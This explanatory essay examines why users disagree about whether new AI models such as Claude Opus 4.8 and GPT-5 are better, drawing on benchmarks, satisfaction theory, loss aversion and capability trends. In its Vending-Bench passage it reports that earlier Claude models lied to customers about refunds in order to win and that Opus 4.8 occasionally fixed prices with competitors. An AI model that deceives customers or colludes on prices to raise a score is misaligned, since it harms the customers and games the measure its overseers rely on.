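# Why users disagree about whether a new AI model is better, and what their impressions are worth

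## One release, opposite verdicts

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text and computer code by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The companies that build these models release new versions every few months. The test scores published with each release usually show an improvement, but within hours some users say the new model is much better than the last one and others say it is worse. Users disagreed in this way about GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, and have done so about smaller releases since.

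Claude Opus 4.8, from the American company Anthropic, is a well-documented case. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 six weeks later, on 28 May, according to its product page, *Claude Opus 4.8*. Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model presents it as an upgrade to 4.8. In the announcement of 4.8, Anthropic told users to expect "a modest but tangible improvement", and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found it refreshing that an AI lab would describe a release so plainly.

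### The scores

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a document called a system card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the model beats its predecessor on nearly every test of ability, usually by a few points. The results selected below run from the largest gain, in percentage points, to the losses.

| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
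| USAMO 2026 | Prove six problems from the US mathematical olympiad | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete computer tasks by typing commands | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out a business workflow across many apps | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Solve problems in real, actively maintained software | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer questions at the edge of expert knowledge | 46.9% | 49.8% |
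| SWE-bench Verified | Solve an easier set of software problems | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Toolathlon | Do office, shopping and research tasks with software tools | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| Vending-Bench 2, maximum effort | Run a simulated vending-machine business for a year | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The difference in the last row is substantial. In Vending-Bench, each model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep a vending machine stocked and set prices. Its score is the money left in the bank. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company that built the test, reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, paid honest suppliers about twice the price, often left the machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document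 about a hundred times in a run. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, the company's test of spatial reasoning. Andon Labs found one marked improvement: Opus 4.8 did not lie to customers about refunds in order to win, as recent Claude models had, although it still occasionally fixed prices with competitors.

So the new model scored slightly higher on most tasks, far higher in olympiad mathematics, and far lower at running a simulated shop.

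### The reactions

The reviewers at Every, a company that publishes a newsletter and makes software, were delighted. In *Vibe Check* (2026), they wrote that Anthropic "should've rounded up to 5" and that nobody on the staff would have been surprised by the name Opus 5. The new model scored 30 points higher than Opus 4.7 on their coding test, and the score on their writing test rose from 63 to 79.6. One reviewer, Katie Parrott, had lost some trust in Anthropic after Opus 4.7 but now had a model she could rely on to get the work done.

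Steve Yegge, a programmer with a long-running blog, had a miserable time with the model. He granted that it was the smartest model most people had ever seen, but said that when he asked it to review a post, it objected to whatever was bold or funny, and the post ended up better informed but much worse to read. Another developer, who posts as Theo, replied that he felt almost exactly the opposite, and that this was the first Anthropic model he had enjoyed since Opus 4.5. A third user complained of endless fabrications and called the release a huge regression.

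Willison highlighted a passage of the system card that counts against that last complaint. Anthropic compared six models on how often they state something false, and Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate on every test, mainly because it declined to answer when it was unsure and much less because it knew more. The user may still have seen real fabrications, since a model with a low average rate can produce several in one afternoon.

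Some people could not see a difference at all. In craigmart's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News that drew more than a thousand comments in about a day, a commenter called NiloCK could not "firmly grasp" any gain in Opus 4.6 or 4.7, the two versions before 4.8, over the memory of Opus 4.5. NiloCK called the impression fuzzy and guessed that either the models had become too good for this user to tell apart, or each step was too small to notice and a sudden return to 4.5 would be obvious at once. NiloCK also predicted that users would complain more and more about new versions bringing no benefit, "even when the payoff may actually be real".

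People with strong reactions are more likely to post, so these comments show how widely opinions differed but not how many users held each one.

### What a release changes

Users received the Opus 4.8 model and other changes on the same day, so a verdict on "the new model" could be about any of them.

The model itself is a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Willison noted that Opus 4.8 could still take in a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once and that its knowledge still ended in January 2026.

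Training also shapes a model's default behaviour, such as how long its answers are, how readily it objects, and whether it asks before going ahead. Anthropic had worked on honesty in particular, and reported that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Every noticed that Opus 4.8 waited for instructions where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went ahead without them. A change like this can please one person and irritate another, even if both are right about what the model did.

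Results also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends thinking before it answers. With this release, Anthropic added the control to its ordinary chat application, with "high" as the default and two levels above it. On Every's coding test, Opus 4.8 scored 63 out of 100 at extra-high effort, just ahead of GPT-5.5, but only 42 at high. A programmer who kept the default was using the setting that scored 42, while most of the figures in the system card come from maximum effort. But more thinking can also make results worse. In the vending-machine test, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 at high effort, nearly double its result at maximum, though still short of the $7,971 that Opus 4.7 made at high. Andon Labs suspects that the longer reasoning filled the model's working memory, which forced it to condense its notes more than twice as often and so to forget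 more.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Examples include Claude Code, Anthropic's program for software work, and OpenAI's Codex. On the day of the release, Anthropic added a feature to Claude Code that lets the model split a big job among hundreds of copies of itself. Harnesses also affect test scores. In a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic measured 84.3% for Opus 4.8 working alone and 88.5% when one copy delegated the searching to others. On another test, Toolathlon, Anthropic reports 59.3% for Opus 4.7, while the public leaderboard lists 52.8% for the same model, because the two runs used different harnesses and effort settings. That gap is more than ten times the gain from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 on the same test.

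One person can also prefer one company's model but another company's harness. Dan Shipper, who runs Every, named Opus 4.8 his favourite of the leading models but kept using GPT-5.5 for daily work because he found Codex much better than Anthropic's desktop application.

The price stayed the same, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The price of a faster mode, which runs at two and a half times the speed, fell by two-thirds to $10 and $50. But a job could still cost more if the model used more tokens. In the vending-machine runs, according to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at the same setting.

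### Benchmarks, informal tests and blind comparisons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run in the same way on several models. For the olympiad result, Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 the six problems ten times each. A model from Google rewrote every proof in neutral wording, three models graded each proof against a written scheme, and the lowest of the three grades counted. The contest took place in March 2026, after Anthropic had collected almost all of the training data, so the model had almost certainly not seen the answers. These steps make the comparison fair, but it covers only six problems in one field, and it is up to readers to decide how much olympiad proofs resemble the work they have in mind.

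In an informal test, or vibe-test, users try the model on their own prompts and judge it by feel. Willison is known for asking new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He had Opus 4.8 do it once at each of five effort levels. He knew which level had produced each drawing, and he judged the one at maximum, which cost 43 cents, clearly the best. Many informal tests are more extensive, consisting of days of real work, but the user still picks the task, sets the standard and knows the name of the model. Reviewers can also use both methods, as those at Every do when they publish their impressions together with scores from tests they built.

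A blind comparison removes the name. The judge sees two answers to the same task, does not know which model wrote which, and picks the better one. GDPval-AA, run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, works this way. Models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for 220 tasks drawn from 44 occupations, and the judgements on pairs of outputs feed a rating like the one chess players have. If one model stands *d* points above another, the rating implies that it wins this share of their pairings:

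1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Anthropic gives the ratings as 1890 for Opus 4.8 and 1753 for Opus 4.7. The 137-point difference implies that Opus 4.8 would win about 69% of pairings. That is a clear lead, but the older model's work would still be preferred in roughly three pairings out of ten, even when judges don't know which model produced it. It would therefore not be unusual for a user who tried both models on a single task to prefer Opus 4.7.

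### Why verdicts differ, and what they are worth

Arguments about a new model usually confuse why users' verdicts differ with how much weight any of those verdicts deserves. A complaint may be valid even when someone can explain it, for example by saying that the user set the effort too low or expected too much, but people who have such an explanation tend to dismiss the complaint. Two programmers who tried Opus 4.8, one at high effort and the other at extra-high, could disagree sharply and both be right about what they had used. A user who came to the model in a bad mood may still have found a real fault. Two people can also agree about a release when neither has good grounds.

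There are three main explanations for why users disagree about the same release. They start from different baselines and expectations, so a model that relieves one user can disappoint another. They also do different work, and a release can improve performance on some tasks while leaving it unchanged or making it worse on others. Finally, they may have used different effort settings, harnesses or versions while thinking they were judging the same thing.

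People disagree about how much weight users' impressions deserve. Some argue that direct use deserves the most trust, because people who work with a model every day notice things that no fixed set of tasks records. Others argue that systematic measurement should come first, because personal impressions rest on too few cases and are too easily influenced by what the user has heard about the model.

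## First explanation: users start from different baselines and expectations

Two people can give the same model the same prompts, read the same answers, agree on how many tasks it finished and still disagree about whether it is an improvement. They may be comparing it with different things. One user might compare it with the free version she used last month, another with the best model on the market, and a third with the product the company's chief executive described at the launch.

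If most arguments about new releases are like this, they come from differences between users and have little to do with the model. That would explain why users reach verdicts within hours, since they already have expectations and need only a few prompts to notice a gap between those expectations and what the model does. It would also explain why people change their minds about a model that hasn't changed. Researchers in marketing and psychology described both effects in customers of ordinary products and services long before chatbots existed.

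### Satisfaction as a comparison

Richard Oliver, a marketing researcher, set out the standard theory of customer satisfaction in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). He proposed that satisfaction depends on what the customer expected and on disconfirmation, the gap between how well a product performs and how well the customer expected it to perform. Disconfirmation is positive when the product beats the expectation and negative when it falls short. Oliver's two-stage field study of people who did and did not have a flu vaccination supported the theory.

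A common way to write the theory is

*S* = *a* + *b*·*E* + *c*·(*P* − *E*)

where *S* is satisfaction, *E* is the expectation, *P* is the performance the customer perceives, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers estimate from data. The expectation appears twice, and its two effects pull in opposite directions. Collecting the terms gives

*S* = *a* + *c*·*P* + (*b* − *c*)·*E*

High hopes make people less satisfied with the same product if *c* is larger than *b*, and more satisfied if *b* is larger. If the two are equal, only performance affects satisfaction. The psychologist Tom Schiebler (2019) raised this problem in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, a critical review of the field. The familiar advice not to promise too much therefore holds only if the gap counts for more than the expectation itself.

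Tse and Wilton later found in a laboratory experiment that performance affects satisfaction directly, as well as through the gap between performance and expectations (*Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, 1988). This makes sense, because someone who expects an excellent model and gets one is usually pleased, even though the gap is zero.

The theory has trouble with the opposite case, in which a customer expects a bad product and gets one. The product matches the expectation exactly, but the customer is unlikely to be satisfied. *Expectation confirmation theory*, an entry in TheorizeIt, a reference work for information systems researchers, reports that some researchers have therefore proposed other standards of comparison, including what the customer wants and the customer's past experience of the product. For a new language model, past experience means the baseline, which is the earlier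 model as the user remembers it. A user can therefore judge a release against both the old model and the new one they had imagined.

### One model, three users

Suppose a company replaces a model that completed 60% of a set of tasks with one that completes 70%. One user expected 65%, so the new model is 5 points better than expected. Another expected 85%, so it is 15 points worse than expected. A third skipped the last release and was still using a model that completed 40%, so this user sees a 30-point improvement.

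Prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between risky options, offers a way to estimate how strongly each of them would feel this. Its central idea is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and care much less about the total they end up with. They also show loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, expressed the value of a change *x* as

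*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The 2.25 is their median estimate of loss aversion. The exponent, also a median estimate, makes each additional point count slightly less than the one before. Leaving it out simplifies the arithmetic, and the table shows the results with and without it.

| User | Reference point | Gap | Felt gap, losses × 2.25 | Felt gap, full formula |
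|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a small step | 65% | +5 | +5 | +4 |
| Expected a great leap | 85% | −15 | −34 | −24 |
| Came from a much weaker model | 40% | +30 | +30 | +20 |

In either version, the second user's disappointment is stronger than the third user's delight, although the third user's gap is twice as large. The three users would probably disagree about the model, even though each saw it complete 70 of 100 tasks.

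The second user also knows that the new model beats the old one by 10 points. This person can truthfully say both that the model is better and that it is disappointing. Other people may read only one of those statements.

The figure of 2.25 needs some caution because it comes from choices about money. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between hypothetical gambles. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. In *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the average between 1.8 and 2.1. They also cite an earlier analysis of 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands, which is closer to choosing between chatbots. Its estimate was 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. At 1.49, the second user's shortfall feels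 like 22 points instead of 34, and the third user's delight becomes the stronger feeling.

The example also assumes that a missed expectation feels like a loss, even though the second user is 10 points better off than before. Someone who loses $100 may mind much more than someone who hoped to gain $100 and didn't.

### Hype can raise ratings or lower them

So far the example assumes that all three users perceive the 70% correctly and differ only in how they feel about it. Expectations may also change what people perceive. Psychologists have proposed two ways this could happen, which work in opposite directions.

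The first is assimilation, in which a judgement moves towards what the person expected. If it moves a quarter of the way, the user who expected 85% would experience the model as completing about 74% of tasks, and the user who expected 65% would experience it as completing about 69%. The more hopeful user would rate the same model higher, so hype would help the company.

The second is contrast, in which a person exaggerates the gap between what they expected and what they got. If both users exaggerate it by a quarter, the one who expected 85% experiences about 66% and the one who expected 65% experiences about 71%, so hype would make the model seem worse.

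Psychologists have two main explanations for assimilation. The first is that people who have chosen a product dislike evidence that they chose badly, and reduce the discomfort by judging the product more kindly. As Schiebler points out, this explains assimilation when a product falls short of expectations but not when it exceeds them. The second, which covers both cases, is that people treat an expectation as a hypothesis and then notice and remember whatever confirms it. Someone who has heard that a model is brilliant will remember its brilliant answers. Contrast theorists argue instead that surprise makes people exaggerate the difference between what they expected and what they got.

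Which effect is stronger may depend on the size of the gap between expectations and performance. *Consumer Dissatisfaction* (Anderson, 1973) compared four psychological theories and found that people may judge a product less favourably when it falls very far short of high expectations than when the shortfall is somewhat smaller. On this view, a company can benefit from exaggerating a little, but beyond some point exaggeration makes customers judge the product less favourably.

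Schiebler's meta-analysis of earlier studies supports assimilation overall. Across 82 samples with about 19,000 people, those who expected more were somewhat more satisfied, whereas they would have been less satisfied if contrast were the stronger effect. The strength of the relationship varied with the kind of study, as these correlations show (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

| Studies | Correlation between expectation and satisfaction |
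|---|---|
| All | 0.29 |
| Of services | 0.33 |
| Of products | 0.23 |
| In everyday settings | 0.34 |
| In laboratories | 0.19 |
| Surveys that asked everything at one time | 0.40 |
| Surveys that followed people over time | 0.27 |
| Experiments | 0.18 |

Schiebler suggests that assimilation is stronger for services because their quality is harder to judge, and stronger in everyday settings because people there are more confident in their expectations. Both conditions apply to a new chatbot in its first hours, when users have seen little of it and much of what they have seen is hard to check. So hype should tend to raise ratings at first, especially for tasks such as giving advice or explaining history, and less for programming, where users can test the code by running it.

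The surveys that asked all their questions at once, after people had used the product, probably overstate the effect, because people may adjust their memory of what they expected to fit their experience. Almost every forum post about a new model has the same weakness, since a user who writes "I expected more" is describing an expectation that nobody recorded at the time.

A user who writes that a model fell short of expectations may often just mean that it was bad. When researchers ask people directly whether a product was better or worse than expected, the answers track satisfaction very closely. In 11 of the 113 studies that Schiebler combined, the correlation was 0.8 or higher, about what one would expect from asking the same question twice. If people were subtracting what they expected from how the product performed, those who expected more should have rated it worse relative to their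 expectations, but they rated it slightly better.

Satisfaction was also much more strongly related to perceived performance (0.65) than to expectations. In Schiebler's own experiment, expectations had no effect on satisfaction.

There is less evidence about language models. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information through a chatbot, found that users were more satisfied with a session when more of the answers exceeded their expectations, and less satisfied when more fell short. Both correlations were weak, at 0.17 and −0.14. Their similar size gives no sign that answers that fell short mattered twice as much as answers that exceeded expectations, though correlations are a poor way to compare the two effects. The subtitle of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that users' evaluations reflect expectations more than performance.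 The way to test this is to change what people are told about a model while keeping the model the same.

### GPT-5: a big number after a long wait

Expectations for GPT-5 were very high. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people expected its successor about a year later. Krietzberg recounts in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* that the company instead spent more than two years releasing models with names like GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. Each had improvements that might have gone into a single GPT-5. By August 2025, users had already received much of the progress since GPT-4, but the number still suggested a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

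OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised expectations further. He had spoken of being "scared" of what the model could do, according to Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*. Shortly before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars (The Week, *GPT-5*). At the launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert (quoted in Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*). The company also advertised "the best answer, every time", Fortune (2025) reported that day.

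John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, described a nearly textbook case of negative disconfirmation to Krietzberg. He did not doubt that the model would be better, but he had been hoping for much better handling of video or a significant link with hardware. He called the model "a disappointment relative to what people are expecting", given the big version number, and said that it should have been called GPT-4.2. On his account, the same model would have disappointed fewer people under that name.

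The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came to a similar view in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a collection of early reactions. He thought GPT-5 was a good set of models but not a great one, and he listed the name and the hype first among the reasons reactions were so confused.

The hype can explain the disappointment only if it worked through contrast or through the gap itself, since assimilation would have made people judge the model more favorably. Anderson's result could reconcile the two, because a comparison with the Death Star may well lie beyond the point at which exaggeration stops helping. But this is a guess made after the event, and if users had loved GPT-5, we could have used the same theory to credit the hype.

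### Coming from GPT-4o or from o3

Users also came to GPT-5 from different models. Many ChatGPT users had tried only GPT-4o, which answered quickly. People who took the trouble to select o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, were used to stronger results. Nabeel Qureshi, one of the users in Mowshowitz's collection, saw the biggest improvement in the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which he called a "huge upgrade" for the median user. He found the thinking version of GPT-5 sometimes better and sometimes worse than o3, and often asked both the same question. According to another passage in the collection, most people used ChatGPT for free, barely knew that o3 existed, and were now going from no thinking to some.

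This explanation applies to the third user in the worked example. Someone who has only used a fast, simple model gets several releases' worth of progress at once when they switch to the new model, while someone who tried every release has already seen most of that progress.

But former o3 users did not all react alike. The economist Tyler Cowen found GPT-5 much better than o3 on the topics that interest him. A programmer who posts as Taelin had used o3 for everything except coding, and called GPT-5 a leap after it solved several debugging problems that no earlier model had solved for him. Mowshowitz reversed Qureshi's ranking, finding the thinking version a substantial upgrade over o3 but the ordinary version not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o in typical use. Some of this confusion arose because ChatGPT used software called a router to choose which version answered each question,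 so people with the same baseline could be judging different models.

This explanation has greater difficulty accounting for devoted users of GPT-4o, who made many of the angriest complaints even though they should have seen the largest improvement. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. The critic Gary Marcus reported that 3,000 people petitioned to get an older model back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and Altman later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

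*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT, found that 27.2% of posts from 7 to 14 August 2025 contained at least one of three complaints. Frustration with a version of the product appeared in 12.2% of posts, anger about the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control in 11.3%, and missing or deleted conversations in 7.6%. The last two have little to do with how intelligent people had expected GPT-5 to be. Emotional attachment played a part in at least 30.5% of the complaints.

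Some of these users judged models by something other than intelligence. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others complained about losing a dependable tool for their business, or about not being allowed to choose.

Loss aversion can account for much of this if people have a separate reference point for each quality they care about. Suppose a user thinks GPT-5 is 10 points better at solving problems and 6 points worse as company. If both qualities matter equally, the model is 4 points better overall. But if losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the 6-point loss feels like 13.5 points and outweighs the gain. This may be why people so often resent changes that are improvements on balance. Allowing each user several reference points also makes the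 theory harder to disprove, because almost any reaction will fit if researchers infer those points from the complaints. A fair test would have to record, before the release, what people valued and expected.

### A launch that promised little

Nine months later, Anthropic took the opposite approach with Opus 4.8. Only six weeks after the previous model, it promised a "modest but tangible improvement" and raised the version number by just 0.1, so users had little reason to expect a major advance.

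Some of the reactions fit the theory well. Every's reviewers said the model deserved the name Opus 5, which is an example of positive disconfirmation. One of them had lost trust in the company after Opus 4.7, so her baseline was low. But Steve Yegge was still miserable with the model, and another user called it a huge regression. If official promises were the main cause of disagreement, a modest promise should have produced milder and more similar verdicts, but it didn't clearly do so.

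The comparison with GPT-5 is only suggestive. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and many of them lost a model they liked on the day GPT-5 launched. That alone could have made users far angrier about that launch than the other, whatever the two companies had said beforehand. Users also get expectations from sources other than the companies. Someone who had read an enthusiastic review of Opus 4.8 might have expected much more than Anthropic had promised.

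### Getting used to a better model

A user's reference point can also move after the release. The psychologist Harry Helson proposed in the 1940s that people form an adaptation level from their past experience and judge new experiences by how much they differ from it. Oliver built his theory of satisfaction on this idea. As people get used to something better, they start to judge everything else against it.

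Suppose again that a user moves from a model that completed 40% of tasks to one that completes 70%, and that each week their reference point moves a quarter of the remaining distance towards 70%. The improvement feels like 30 points on the first day, about 9 points after four weeks, and 3 points after eight. The model is as good as it was, but the user is no longer impressed. If the tasks in the ninth week happen to be harder and the model completes only 60% of them, that is 7 points below the user's new reference point of 67%. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, this feels like a drop of about 16 points, and the user may suspect that the company has secretly made the model worse.

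In *It's just a model* (September 2026), J. M. Duke, who runs a small software business, described such a change of feeling. When OpenAI launched its new model, Astra, demonstrations of games and 3D graphics were everywhere, and Duke briefly wondered whether software was now a solved problem. Duke then tried Astra on a few real problems and found it very good. It handled nearly all of them well, and when it failed, it usually lacked information or the means to act. But the excitement had gone. Duke recalled the same "sense of wonder followed by disillusion" with Fable, a model from Anthropic.

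Adaptation explains part of this account. Duke wrote that Astra was extremely competent at tasks that faster, cheaper models had already solved. Work that would have amazed a programmer a few years earlier had become the least that Duke expected. The demonstrations had also raised hopes that Astra did not meet in daily work, which is ordinary disconfirmation. But if the cheaper models did the tasks they had already solved just as well as Astra, Duke was right to see no improvement there, and no psychological explanation is needed. Duke made no formal comparison, so it is hard to separate these possibilities.

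Reactions to GPT-4o may show the same process over a longer period. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases several complaints about GPT-4o. One user on a paid plan had asked it every day whether it could use the camera yet, and it kept saying no. Another complained that OpenAI always delivered the hype first and the product later. By the time OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, other users were treating it as the standard and found that GPT-5 fell short. These were probably different people, so the posts do not prove that anyone adapted.

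If adaptation is common, users will underrate models they have had for a while, and taking an improvement away would be the best way to find out what it was worth. NiloCK, the Hacker News commenter who could barely detect any progress since Opus 4.5, still guessed that a return to the older model would be obvious at once.

### Failures that expectations cannot explain

Differences in baselines and expectations best explain general verdicts, such as "underwhelming" or "a leap". They explain much less when a user names a task that used to work and now fails.

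A Reddit user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* had asked GPT-4o to critique fiction, and it had picked up symbolism, irony and subtext without being asked. GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and responded as if it had read a story that it clearly had not. The praise for GPT-4o may owe something to a fond memory. But anyone with the story and GPT-5's critique could check whether the critique describes things that are not in the story, and they would find the same errors whatever they had expected of the model.

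High hopes may have made this user angrier about those errors and more likely to post about them. Two errors in one session could also be bad luck, since GPT-4o made things up too. To find out whether the new model is worse at this work, someone would have to give both models the same stories several times. The user's hopes would not affect the result. Nor can users' hopes explain why Opus 4.8 finished the simulated vending-machine business with far less money than Opus 4.7 did, because that test involved no users.

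## What a calibrated expectation of a new model would be

Expectations of new models are calibrated if, on average over many releases, they match the improvements that follow. Someone with calibrated expectations would still find some releases better than expected and others worse, but these surprises would roughly cancel out over the years.

To form a calibrated expectation of a new model, a person needs a measure of how good models are and a record of how fast the best score has risen. They can then describe a release as "above trend" or "below trend" instead of "impressive" or "disappointing". A release can be on trend and still disappoint nearly everyone if they were hoping for two years of progress from a single release. Other people can check a claim that a model is below trend, because it refers to a specific measure and rate.

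Two measures cover enough models and years to show a trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the longest tasks models can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take humans.

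METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR then gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on every task. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

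*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than people do. Even for a model with a two-hour horizon, the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

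In the original data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

That rate is more certain than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all off by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular release is above or below trend.

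Equal ratios between time horizons may not be equally large steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

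### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because nearly every model scores close to zero at first and close to 100% later. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder.

The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

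1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its slope, which controls how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, for every model and benchmark at once. It makes no assumption that newer models are better. The value of *C* is the index. Its scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

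The slope strongly affects how much a benchmark score rises for a given gain on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6.

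### Six weeks or a year

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it should be 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long after *m* months. That is 1.3 times as long after six weeks (about 1.4 months) and 10 times as long after a year.

The success curve converts these factors into success rates, which are closer to what a user experiences. A LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% chance of success on tasks of 25 minutes and a 50% chance on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. These figures give a *k* of about 0.57. The third column below covers tasks that the user's old model completed half the time, on the assumption that later models have curves of the same shape.

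| Time between the two models | Horizon multiplied by | Success on tasks the old model did half the time | Gain on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 55% | 1.6 points |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 62% | 3.5 points |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 72% | 7 points |
| 1 year | 10 | 87% | 14 points |

Suppose two people each try the new model on twenty tasks of this kind. The first has been using its six-week-old predecessor and should see about eleven successes instead of ten, though luck will often shift the count by more than that in either direction. The second skipped a year of releases and should see about seventeen instead of ten. The first might reasonably report no change and the second a very large one, and both would be describing what they saw accurately.

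These figures describe the frontier, the best result from any company's model at each date, rather than any one line of models. A company can fall behind for six months and then catch up in a single release, or release a cheaper model not meant to be its best. Someone who switches from one company's model to another's may therefore see a larger or smaller change than they would expect from the dates. METR also doesn't measure every release. It listed Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a horizon, so nobody can use its figures to check whether the step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was the expected 1.3.

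The expected rate of improvement also has to be up to date. When the doubling time was seven months, the horizon grew to only 3.3 times its length in a year. A user who formed expectations then and never revised them would now find most yearly upgrades astonishing.

### GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra against the trend

GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4. The website Globaia, using Epoch AI's data, puts GPT-4 at 122 on the index, so GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 28 points higher. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 improved dramatically on GPT-4, as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, on the benchmarks people cared about at the time of each release.

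GPT-5 was a small advance over o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. It scored 3 points higher than o3's 147. At 14 points a year, the trend predicted a gain of about 4 points, and the uncertainty in o3's score is larger than the difference between the predicted and actual gains.

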